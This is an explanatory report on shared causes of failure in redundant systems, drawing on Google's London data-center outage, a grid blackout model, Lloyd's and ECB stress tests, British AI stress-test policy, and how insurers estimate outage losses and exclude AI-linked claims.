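| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

If 10 percent of generator failures have a shared cause, two generators fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and adding a third barely helps. Reducing the shared portion from 10 to 1 percent helps far more, because it cuts the chance of a joint failure to about a fifth of its previous level.

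The shared portion is hard to measure by testing. A company would need about 2,700 tests in a row without a joint failure, or nearly 700 years of quarterly tests, to show with 95 percent confidence that two generators fail together less than 0.11 percent of the time.

Engineers have to look for shared causes of failure in the design. Using equipment from different vendors avoids some of them, but not if both vendors use the same part or make the same mistake, as programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Staged updates keep a bad change from reaching every machine at once. They work best when the fault appears quickly, but the defect behind Microsoft's November outage stayed hidden for more than three months. Separate control systems help if they also have separate sensors and power supplies.

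In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 80 percent of operators included their electrical systems in risk assessments, but only 39 percent included systemic risk from outside suppliers.

### Google's London outage

Google's London data center had several layers of backup when a cable fault cut its power on 20 October 2026. It had two main power feeds, a standby connection, a bank of generators, and batteries that could run the site for about five minutes. A controller was supposed to start the generators, with a second controller as backup.

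Google Cloud (2026) describes how these layers failed. A routine generator test on 14 October had revealed problems, and workers had opened the circuit breaker on feed B to make repairs. That left the site running on feed A alone when an underground cable outside it failed at 6:53 a.m.

The controllers should have started the generators at once, but their sensors measured voltage on the utility's side of the breakers. Feed B was still live there, although the open breaker kept its power out of the building. The program didn't check the breaker's position, so it treated feed B as a working supply. The backup controller used the same program and sensors and produced the same wrong result.

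Staff tried to remotely switch the site to another supply, but the controller blocked the command because of the voltage reading on feed B. The servers began losing power at about 7:00. Staff connected the standby supply, which came on at 7:54.

Checking the breaker's position would have helped, but a second controller from another manufacturer might not have helped if it had relied on the same voltage sensors. The flaw was also easy to miss in tests, because it mattered only when one feed failed while the other was live but disconnected.

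Monitoring alerted Google's engineers too late to prevent the outage. The automated alerts went out at 7:04, four minutes after the servers began losing power, because they were triggered by failed requests. A separate alarm for generators that hadn't started within a minute would have given people more time, though still only a few minutes.

Power returned to the data halls by 8:20, but most customers' services did not recover until 1:08 p.m. Many storage devices had shut down abruptly, so engineers checked them before reconnecting customers, to avoid losing data. The lack of power directly accounts for less than a quarter of the outage, and more generators would not have sped up the rest of the recovery.

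The zone's failure also caused trouble in the other two London zones, which never lost power. Programs from the failed zone moved there and used up the spare capacity, and some shared services kept trying to contact the failed zone. Some databases took up to 95 minutes to begin switching over. Other backups worked well. Dataflow, a data-processing service, sent most new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute and lost no data. The separate zones probably made the outage much smaller than it would have been at a single site, but they didn't contain it completely.

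Google corrected the controllers and set a deadline of 15 November for checking sites elsewhere with similar equipment. If any of those sites has the same flaw, the checks may prevent another outage like the one in London. One benefit of using the same design in many places is that an engineer who finds a flaw once can fix it everywhere.

Several redundant cooling systems had already failed at the same time in another zone of Google's London region on 19 July 2022, the day Britain recorded its highest temperature, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022). Cooling units on the same site are exposed to the same heat. In the Netherlands in July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop, followed by a utility breaker opening, led to a cooling failure and an outage of almost 15 hours. Google Cloud (2026) says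 service returned after the data-center provider fixed the failed equipment.

### When backup adds risk

A shared cause of failure limits how much a backup helps, and a backup can even make a system more dangerous. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made this second argument in 2004 about guards at nuclear facilities. More guards should make a theft harder, but each new guard is another person who might help the thieves. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one insider is about 1 percent with ten guards and almost 5 percent with fifty.

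Sagan also described two ways redundancy can affect behavior. People may be less careful when they think someone else is also keeping watch, so two guards can be less than twice as vigilant as one. Managers who feel safer may also take more risks, for example by running a plant harder because it has an extra safety system.

Extra equipment can add risk, much as an unreliable guard can. Suppose each power unit at a site has a 1 percent chance of an ordinary failure, which the other units can cover, and a 0.1 percent chance of a fire that destroys them all. With one unit, the site has a 1.1 percent chance of losing power. A second unit lowers that to 0.21 percent, but a third raises it to 0.30 percent because it adds more risk from fire than it removes from ordinary failures.

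This has happened with the batteries that protect data centers from power cuts. In South Korea in 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a government data center. Uptime Institute reports that the fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and destroyed hundreds of terabytes of government data. Major data-center fires have gradually become more common, and these batteries are one reason, although the growing number of data centers may be another.

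More often, backup equipment fails when a site needs it. Operators who had suffered major power-related outages most often named failures of the UPS (39 percent), followed by utility transfer switches (34 percent) and generators (28 percent). Nobody counts the many times this equipment worked, and without it every interruption in grid power would become an outage.

Sagan's point about risk-taking is harder to apply. Google could repair feed B without shutting down the site because it had other supplies, and redundancy exists largely to allow such repairs. But during the repair, the site depended on an automatic start that didn't work in that configuration. Google has since required extra approval for unusual changes to its data centers, which suggests it too saw a problem in how it managed the repair.

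### How growth can use up the margin

Even a backup that works perfectly may not lower risk for long if growing demand puts the extra capacity into everyday use. Researchers built the OPA grid model, in which upgrades and rising demand roughly balance, to study this process over many years.

Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, simulate the grid one day at a time. Demand grows steadily and varies at random from day to day. Lines sometimes fail by accident, and overloaded lines may fail too. After a blackout, each line that overloaded gets 1 to 10 percent more capacity.

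Over the long run, growth in line capacity has to keep up with growth in demand. If g is the growth rate of demand, u is the size of each upgrade, f is the frequency of blackouts and L is the average number of lines that overload in each one, then

g ∝ u × f × L

If g and u stay the same, f × L must too. A safeguard that halves the number of blackouts would therefore eventually double the average number of lines overloaded in each. In the model, small blackouts show which lines need more capacity. If operators prevent those blackouts and change nothing else, the lines stay weak while demand keeps growing. In related simulations, Carreras, Newman and Dobson found that some measures against small blackouts made large ones more frequent.

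The model also produces two kinds of blackout. In one, lines reach their limits and customers lose power, but no line fails. In the other, several lines fail. The amount of spare generating capacity helps determine which kind is more common, so a measure that reduces one kind may do little to reduce the other. For instance, a new power plant doesn't help if the line that would carry its electricity is already at its limit.

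Some real data fit the idea that growth offsets improvement. An analysis from the 1970s found an average of one American blackout every 14 days, and a later analysis of 15 years of records found one every 13 days. National Law Review's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print* (2026) reports that the North American grid added over 58,000 MW of generating capacity in about a year, and that the number of regions facing elevated risk in summer fell from six to three. Yet NERC's director of reliability assessments warned against concluding that overall risk was declining. If data centers doubled the growth in demand and upgrades stayed the same size, f × L in the model would double.

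However, the model leaves out a lot. It reduces repairs, new equipment, maintenance and changes in operating rules to a single number, and it applies the improvement the day after a blackout. Carreras and colleagues ran it for 80,000 simulated days, or about 219 years, after it had reached a steady state. They doubt that a real grid ever reaches one. Their test networks are also much smaller and simpler than a national grid.

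Carreras and colleagues also acknowledge that real engineers respond to near misses and simulations, though usually with less urgency than to blackouts. Better monitoring could therefore break the pattern by showing which lines are under strain before any customer loses power. But utilities would have to act on the warnings, which FirstEnergy did not do before the 2003 blackout.

### Frequency, ordinary size and extreme size

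Safeguards have probably made outages less frequent at any given data center. A planner can reasonably include that improvement in a forecast for a single site, but shouldn't apply it directly to a whole region or industry, because the number of sites is growing. The evidence for power grids is weaker because a few bad storms account for much of the recent record.

In outages of ordinary size, automatic switching reduces the number of customers affected, and better-prepared crews restore power sooner. The planner can be less sure how large these effects will be. The 45 percent reduction reported by the Department of Energy was among the best results, so a planner without local data should assume a smaller one.

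There is no comparable evidence for extreme outages, because the surveys contain too few of them. Local switching can't do much when a whole region is damaged, and adding copies doesn't reduce the risk from causes that all the copies share. Safeguards may still have prevented some disasters, and operators probably prevented one in Texas in 2021, but outage counts can't show how many were prevented.

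Suppose the planner nevertheless assumed that outages above a million customers would become a third less frequent, in line with the fall in the data-center survey. The expected number over the next thirty years would drop from six to four. But four could easily occur by chance even if the true average were still six, so thirty more years of records might not show whether the planner had been right.

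## Scenarios, reverse stress tests and worst-case bounds

Outage logs record only failures that have already happened, but insurers and regulators still have to decide how much money and equipment to hold in case a new kind of failure occurs. They usually imagine such a failure in detail and estimate its cost. Some start from an unacceptable loss and look for events that could cause it, and engineers may also calculate the largest possible loss.

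### How Lloyd's estimates an unprecedented loss

In 2023, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks, published a scenario in which a cyberattack disables a major payment system. Lloyd's acknowledged that such attacks "have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

The calculation in Lloyd's *Economic impact* starts with the attacked companies' lost business and repair costs. It then adds losses at other businesses that can't operate without payments, as well as the effects of lower productivity and weaker consumer confidence. Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge expressed the total as lost world output over five years and repeated the calculation for three levels of severity. The mildest attack costs $2.2 trillion and the worst $16 trillion. The probability-weighted average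 across the three levels is $3.5 trillion. Allowing for the chance that no such attack happens reduces that to an expected loss of $140 billion.

Dividing the expected loss by the average loss implies a chance of about 4 percent that some version of the attack happens within five years. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32 percent chance, leaving about 0.7 percent for the two worse versions together. Those two account for nearly half the expected loss, so that estimate depends heavily on a very small probability that nobody can check.

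Even the larger probability is ambiguous. Lloyd's describes 3.32 percent both as the chance over five years and as a 1-in-30-year event. A 1-in-30-year event has about a 16 percent chance of happening within five years. A 3.32 percent chance over five years means about once in 150 years. The expected loss fits the five-year reading. Under the 1-in-30-year reading, the mildest attack would contribute almost five times as much to the expected loss.

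British insurers also practice responding to scenarios as they unfold. In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, gave them five hypothetical disasters, including a hurricane, an earthquake and a cyberattack on a supply chain. It released the details in six installments over about three weeks (Lister, 2026, *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise*), so insurers had to estimate losses from incomplete information, as they would in a real disaster. When the PRA published the results in November, Lloyd's welcomed them in *PRA’s Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026) as evidence of its market's resilience.

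### Working backward from a loss

A *reverse stress test* starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to the events that could cause it. The European Central Bank (ECB) ran one on geopolitical risk with 110 banks, and ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes the method:

1. The ECB set the loss. Each bank's core capital, measured as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, had to fall by at least three percentage points, for example from 15 to 12 percent.
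2. Each bank chose the geopolitical events that would be most relevant to its own business. These did not have to be the likeliest events.
3. The bank modeled how those events would reduce its capital, for example through unpaid loans or lower interest income. It also reported the effects on its cash position and its operations.
4. The bank described what it would do in response. It could not assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved.

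The ECB based the size of the loss on past data. In European banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points, and the ECB chose a slightly larger one. It didn't need a past record to decide what might cause the loss.

The banks' scenarios varied widely and included wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks. When the ECB asked which operational problems could arise, 86 banks named cyberattacks, and 57 put them first. Only 44 named a disruption at an outside supplier, and 11 put that first. Each bank could list up to five problems, but the other 66 left suppliers out.

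Comparing the banks revealed a weakness that no bank could have found by itself. About 40 percent planned to sell loans or other assets in the crisis, and 59 percent planned to cut or suspend dividends. The ECB warned that such actions may work less well if many banks take them at once. If all the sellers need the same few buyers, prices will fall. The same problem could arise if thousands of companies planned to switch to the same second cloud provider during an outage.

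Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the required loss. Such a bank might be unusually safe, or its model might respond too weakly to shocks. The ECB found signs of weak model responses, including banks whose loan losses fell in a crisis and banks that lost a lot of capital but had little trouble raising cash. A reverse stress test with a poor model can therefore be falsely reassuring, because it can suggest that only an implausible disaster would harm the bank.

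The regional planner could use the same method for a power company. Suppose the unacceptable outcome is a million customers without power for three days. A hurricane could cause it, and so could a faulty update that disabled the control software at every substation while the vendor's support staff were busy with other utilities. If crews who can operate substations by hand would shorten the outage in both cases, training them is worthwhile even though the planner doesn't know which will happen first.

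### AI stress tests in Britain

In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests. It wanted financial firms to prepare for market shocks that automated systems trigger, and criticized the regulators for a "wait and see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). It also asked the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would bring them under financial regulators' oversight.

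In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the criticism. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank was analyzing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets, and adding AI to its existing cyber and operational tests. It was also working with other countries to simulate when AI trading agents might all sell together. She said that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow rapidly.

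The committee published the regulators' replies on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, thought the Bank was making some progress but said she was perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia" (CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

In July, the Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first critical third parties, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). None of the four mainly develops AI models. Yet outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the AI systems that matter most to British financial firms, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

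In July, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that rapid advances in AI had increased cyber and operational risks to the financial system. In October, an industry group simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider, a few weeks before Microsoft's outage. The Bank then announced that its 2027 test of firms' operational resilience would include a scenario involving the most capable AI models. It also planned a December 2026 exercise on how authorities would handle several AI-related cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

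These plans cover cyberattacks better than the market shocks the committee had asked about. The Bank has discussed making AI turmoil the subject of its next system-wide exercise, which would test how banks, insurers and investors affect one another, but it had not decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Starting with cyber risk is reasonable, since 88 percent of firms answering a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. But the danger of AI systems all selling at once is left mostly to research.

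### Physical ceilings

Someone can always imagine a worse scenario, so engineers also look for limits that no scenario could exceed. A grid cannot lose more demand than its customers are using at the time, and an online service cannot lock out more users than it has. To calculate these limits, a planner needs an up-to-date inventory but no record of past failures. Two such limits are the roughly 6,400 MW of peak demand in Northern Virginia's two main data-center clusters and the 450 million paid seats for Microsoft's commercial software.

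These ceilings are usually much larger than any likely loss. They also limit only what they measure, so the number of Microsoft seats doesn't limit how long an outage could last.

Estimates of probable maximum precipitation, which was intended as a tighter ceiling, depended on which storms had happened to occur and be recorded. Meteorologists took the largest storms on record, calculated how much more rain each would have produced if the air had held as much moisture as possible, and then assumed the same storms could occur over the area upstream of a dam. Later storms exceeded some of the estimates, and the National Academies committee replaced the maximum with an amount of rain that has a very low probability of being exceeded in any year.

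A data-center planner who scaled up the largest past loss and called the result a maximum would repeat this mistake. In Northern Virginia, scaling up the 2024 loss for demand growth gave a figure well below the actual 2026 loss, which stayed within the inventory's 6,400 MW. A planner who reports a maximum should say whether it comes from an inventory or from a scaled-up past loss, because only an inventory gives a true limit.

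An attack-optimization model, which searches for the combination of failures that does the most harm, can provide a ceiling between these two. If a computer proves that losing any five lines on a model grid would cut off at most 1,600 MW, that ceiling holds whether an attacker or a storm causes the loss.

A worst-case bound requires proof that no attack is worse. Without that proof, a computer search that reports the worst attack it has found shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. The 2004 results of Salmeron, Wood and Baldick come from such a search.

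Even a proven ceiling applies only to the model. It assumes that the attacker can disable at most five lines, that the operator responds as modeled, and that the model includes every important way for the failure to spread. It would not cover a faulty software update that opened 30 lines at once.

### A worked bound for a day-long outage

Suppose a provider of email and office software the size of Microsoft fails for a full day. A simple estimate of the direct cost is

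loss = N × h × c × u

where N is the number of people who need the service that day, h is the number of working hours each of them spends without it, c is the loss per person per hour, and u is the share of people without a fallback. Financial Express gives Microsoft's 450 million paid seats, which serve as the highest value of N. The other figures are assumptions, with wide ranges because there is little evidence about them.

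| Input | Low | Middle | High | Total loss if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who need the service (N) | 150 million | 300 million | 450 million | $2.3–6.8 billion |
| Working hours affected (h) | 4 | 6 | 8 | $3–6 billion |
| Loss per hour (c) | $1 | $5 | $50 | $0.9–45 billion |
| Share without a fallback (u) | 20% | 50% | 100% | $1.8–9 billion |

The middle values give a loss of $4.5 billion. The high values give $180 billion and the low ones $120 million, so the highest estimate is 1,500 times the lowest.

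The loss per hour affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 50, compared with 30 for the other three inputs combined. An hour of an average American employee's time costs an employer roughly $50, so the highest value assumes that people without email get nothing done. The middle value assumes that they lose six minutes of useful work in each hour. Finding out how much work past outages prevented, and how much they only delayed, would therefore improve the estimate much more than a more exact count of users would.

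The $180 billion caps only the value of employees' time, and only if that time is worth $50 an hour or less on average. It doesn't cover harm to other people. During Microsoft's outage, British police forces could not receive online crime reports, pharmacies warned of delayed prescriptions, and a European bond repurchase stopped. Permanent data loss would also add to the total.

The formula gives every hour of an outage the same weight, which is probably wrong for long outages. A company can postpone most of its work for an hour, but later in the day a deadline may pass or an email may expire. The inputs can also affect one another. If everyone without email switches to the same messaging service and overloads it, u rises when people most need a fallback.

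Counting users is a poor way to bound the losses from an AI provider's failure. Suppose a company uses a model to answer 1,000 customer calls an hour, with two employees supervising it. If the model fails, the formula gives a loss of at most $100 an hour because it counts only the two employees. If each unanswered call costs the company $5, the real loss is $5,000 an hour. For AI services, a planner should count the tasks that would stop, but there is no public inventory of those tasks that could set a ceiling, as Microsoft's seat count does for users.

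### Why insured losses are smaller

The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated that Microsoft's November 2026 outage would cost insurers $300 to $500 million. That outage lasted about a day, like the one in the worked example. The middle estimate of $4.5 billion is 9 to 15 times the estimated cost to insurers, and the $180 billion ceiling is at least 360 times that cost. These ratios don't measure what share of the loss was insured, because the $4.5 billion is a rough assumption.

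Insurers pay only part of the cost of an outage. Some cyber policies cover malicious attacks but not technical faults like Microsoft's. Others pay only after a waiting period, which the reinsurance broker Marsh Re put at four hours for small companies and 12 hours or more for large ones (Infobae, *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída*, 2026). A company must also prove that it lost income or had extra expenses. A shop that sells through promotional emails may be able to do that, but a firm whose staff caught up the next day probably can't.

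Deductibles and limits reduce payments further, and the companies bear the remaining losses (Teleborsa, *Blackout Microsoft, Morningstar DBRS stima danni assicurati tra 300 e 500 milioni*, 2026). Many companies have no cyber insurance.

Waiting periods also make insured losses grow faster than the outage does. If a policy covers only the time after the first 12 hours, the insurer pays for 12 hours of a 24-hour outage and 36 hours of a 48-hour outage, so doubling the outage triples the payout. This may help explain why Morningstar DBRS warned that an outage lasting several days could cost at least as much as the 2024 CrowdStrike failure. The modeling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses from that failure at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

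Insurers' advisers disagreed about the insured losses from Microsoft's outage. CyberCube expected losses below $100 million, with a cautious maximum of $350 million, while another firm, Kovrr, thought they could reach $700 million (Lebanon24's *تعطل مايكروسوفت 365 في أكثر من 70 دولة*). CyberCube pointed to companies' alternative means of communication and the lack of reports of stolen data or large revenue losses. Its estimate was no more than 2 percent of the world's cyber insurance premiums, according to Al Bayan's *سايبركيوب*. Estimates for hypothetical failures should have much wider ranges, because experts differed this much about a failure whose date, length and cause they knew.

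User reports aren't a good guide to insured losses either. The AWS outage of October 2025 drew more than twice as many reports as Microsoft's. Yet in *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage*, Ali estimates an average loss of only $22 million for American cyber insurers, with a 95 percent chance that it would not exceed $76 million. The two outages are hard to compare exactly, because the AWS figures cover only the United States and come from a different model.

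### Why insurers exclude AI

In late 2025 several American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to approve policies that exclude claims linked to AI. Their main worry is accumulation, where one cause could produce claims from many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the claims instead came from one fault in a shared AI model that has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, the average would still be $100 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the fault appeared. It could charge the same premium in both cases, but in the second it would need about 77 times as much money on hand to survive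 a bad year.

Insurers also have little data for setting prices. Deloitte's Indian firm blames scarce claims records and inconsistent incident reporting, and says insurers are tightening exclusions, according to Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims*. Many insurers may already cover AI without intending to, and exclusions let them stop covering a risk they never assessed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that over 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure is in conventional policies that don't mention AI, and that most of this risk is unpriced.

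The same company estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. It puts the wider cost in the trillions if insurers withdrew, businesses became wary of AI and investors left the industry. By this reasoning, exclusions protect each insurer but could increase the total loss. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider these warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance.

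Some insurers are adding cover rather than withdrawing it. In 2025, Lloyd's introduced a policy that covers losses from AI systems' false answers. Tom Dryden, a cyber insurance broker, says competition has also made it common for policies to cover non-malicious failures at large technology providers. An exclusion leaves the cost of an outage with the customer, who may know even less about the shared fault than the insurer did. It doesn't prevent the outage or reduce its cost to society.

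### Objections to scenarios

Critics of scenarios say that people can test only what they can imagine. The ECB's results give this some support. About a quarter of the banks included a Middle East conflict in a year when one broke out, perhaps because it was in the news. Hardly anyone would have written a scenario about a hidden defect that freezes email servers more than three months after an update.

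A company can prepare for a consequence without imagining its cause. It can easily imagine losing email and chat for a day, and a phone list kept outside the affected system would help whether the cause was a software defect, a cyberattack or a cut cable. This approach works less well when the remedy depends on the cause. Spare servers help after a fire, but not if they have the same defect as the originals.

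The severity of a scenario can also be arbitrary. The ECB could have chosen a loss of two points or five, and an insurer can make a scenario look survivable by choosing a mild one. A company can partly avoid this by making the scenario steadily worse until something essential fails. A hospital might learn this way that it can work without its computers for 36 hours but not longer. It would still have to judge whether a longer outage is likely enough to justify spending money to prepare for it.

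The lack of reliable probabilities is a more serious problem. The ECB did not ask for any, and those in the Lloyd's scenario rest on judgment. But for many decisions, a planner needs to know only whether the probability is above or below a certain level. If a backup costs $10 million a year and would prevent a $1 billion loss, it pays for itself when the chance of that loss is above 1 percent a year. Twenty years without such a failure put the upper limit on that chance at about 15 percent a year, so the record cannot show that the backup is not worth buying.

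If the backup would prevent only a $50 million loss, it would be worth buying only if the chance of that loss were above 20 percent a year. Twenty years without such a loss would then be good evidence against buying it, as long as conditions had stayed the same. For a shared AI model that the company adopted two years ago, the record is too short to decide this, so the planner would need other evidence, such as tests of the model or the experience of companies that adopted it earlier.
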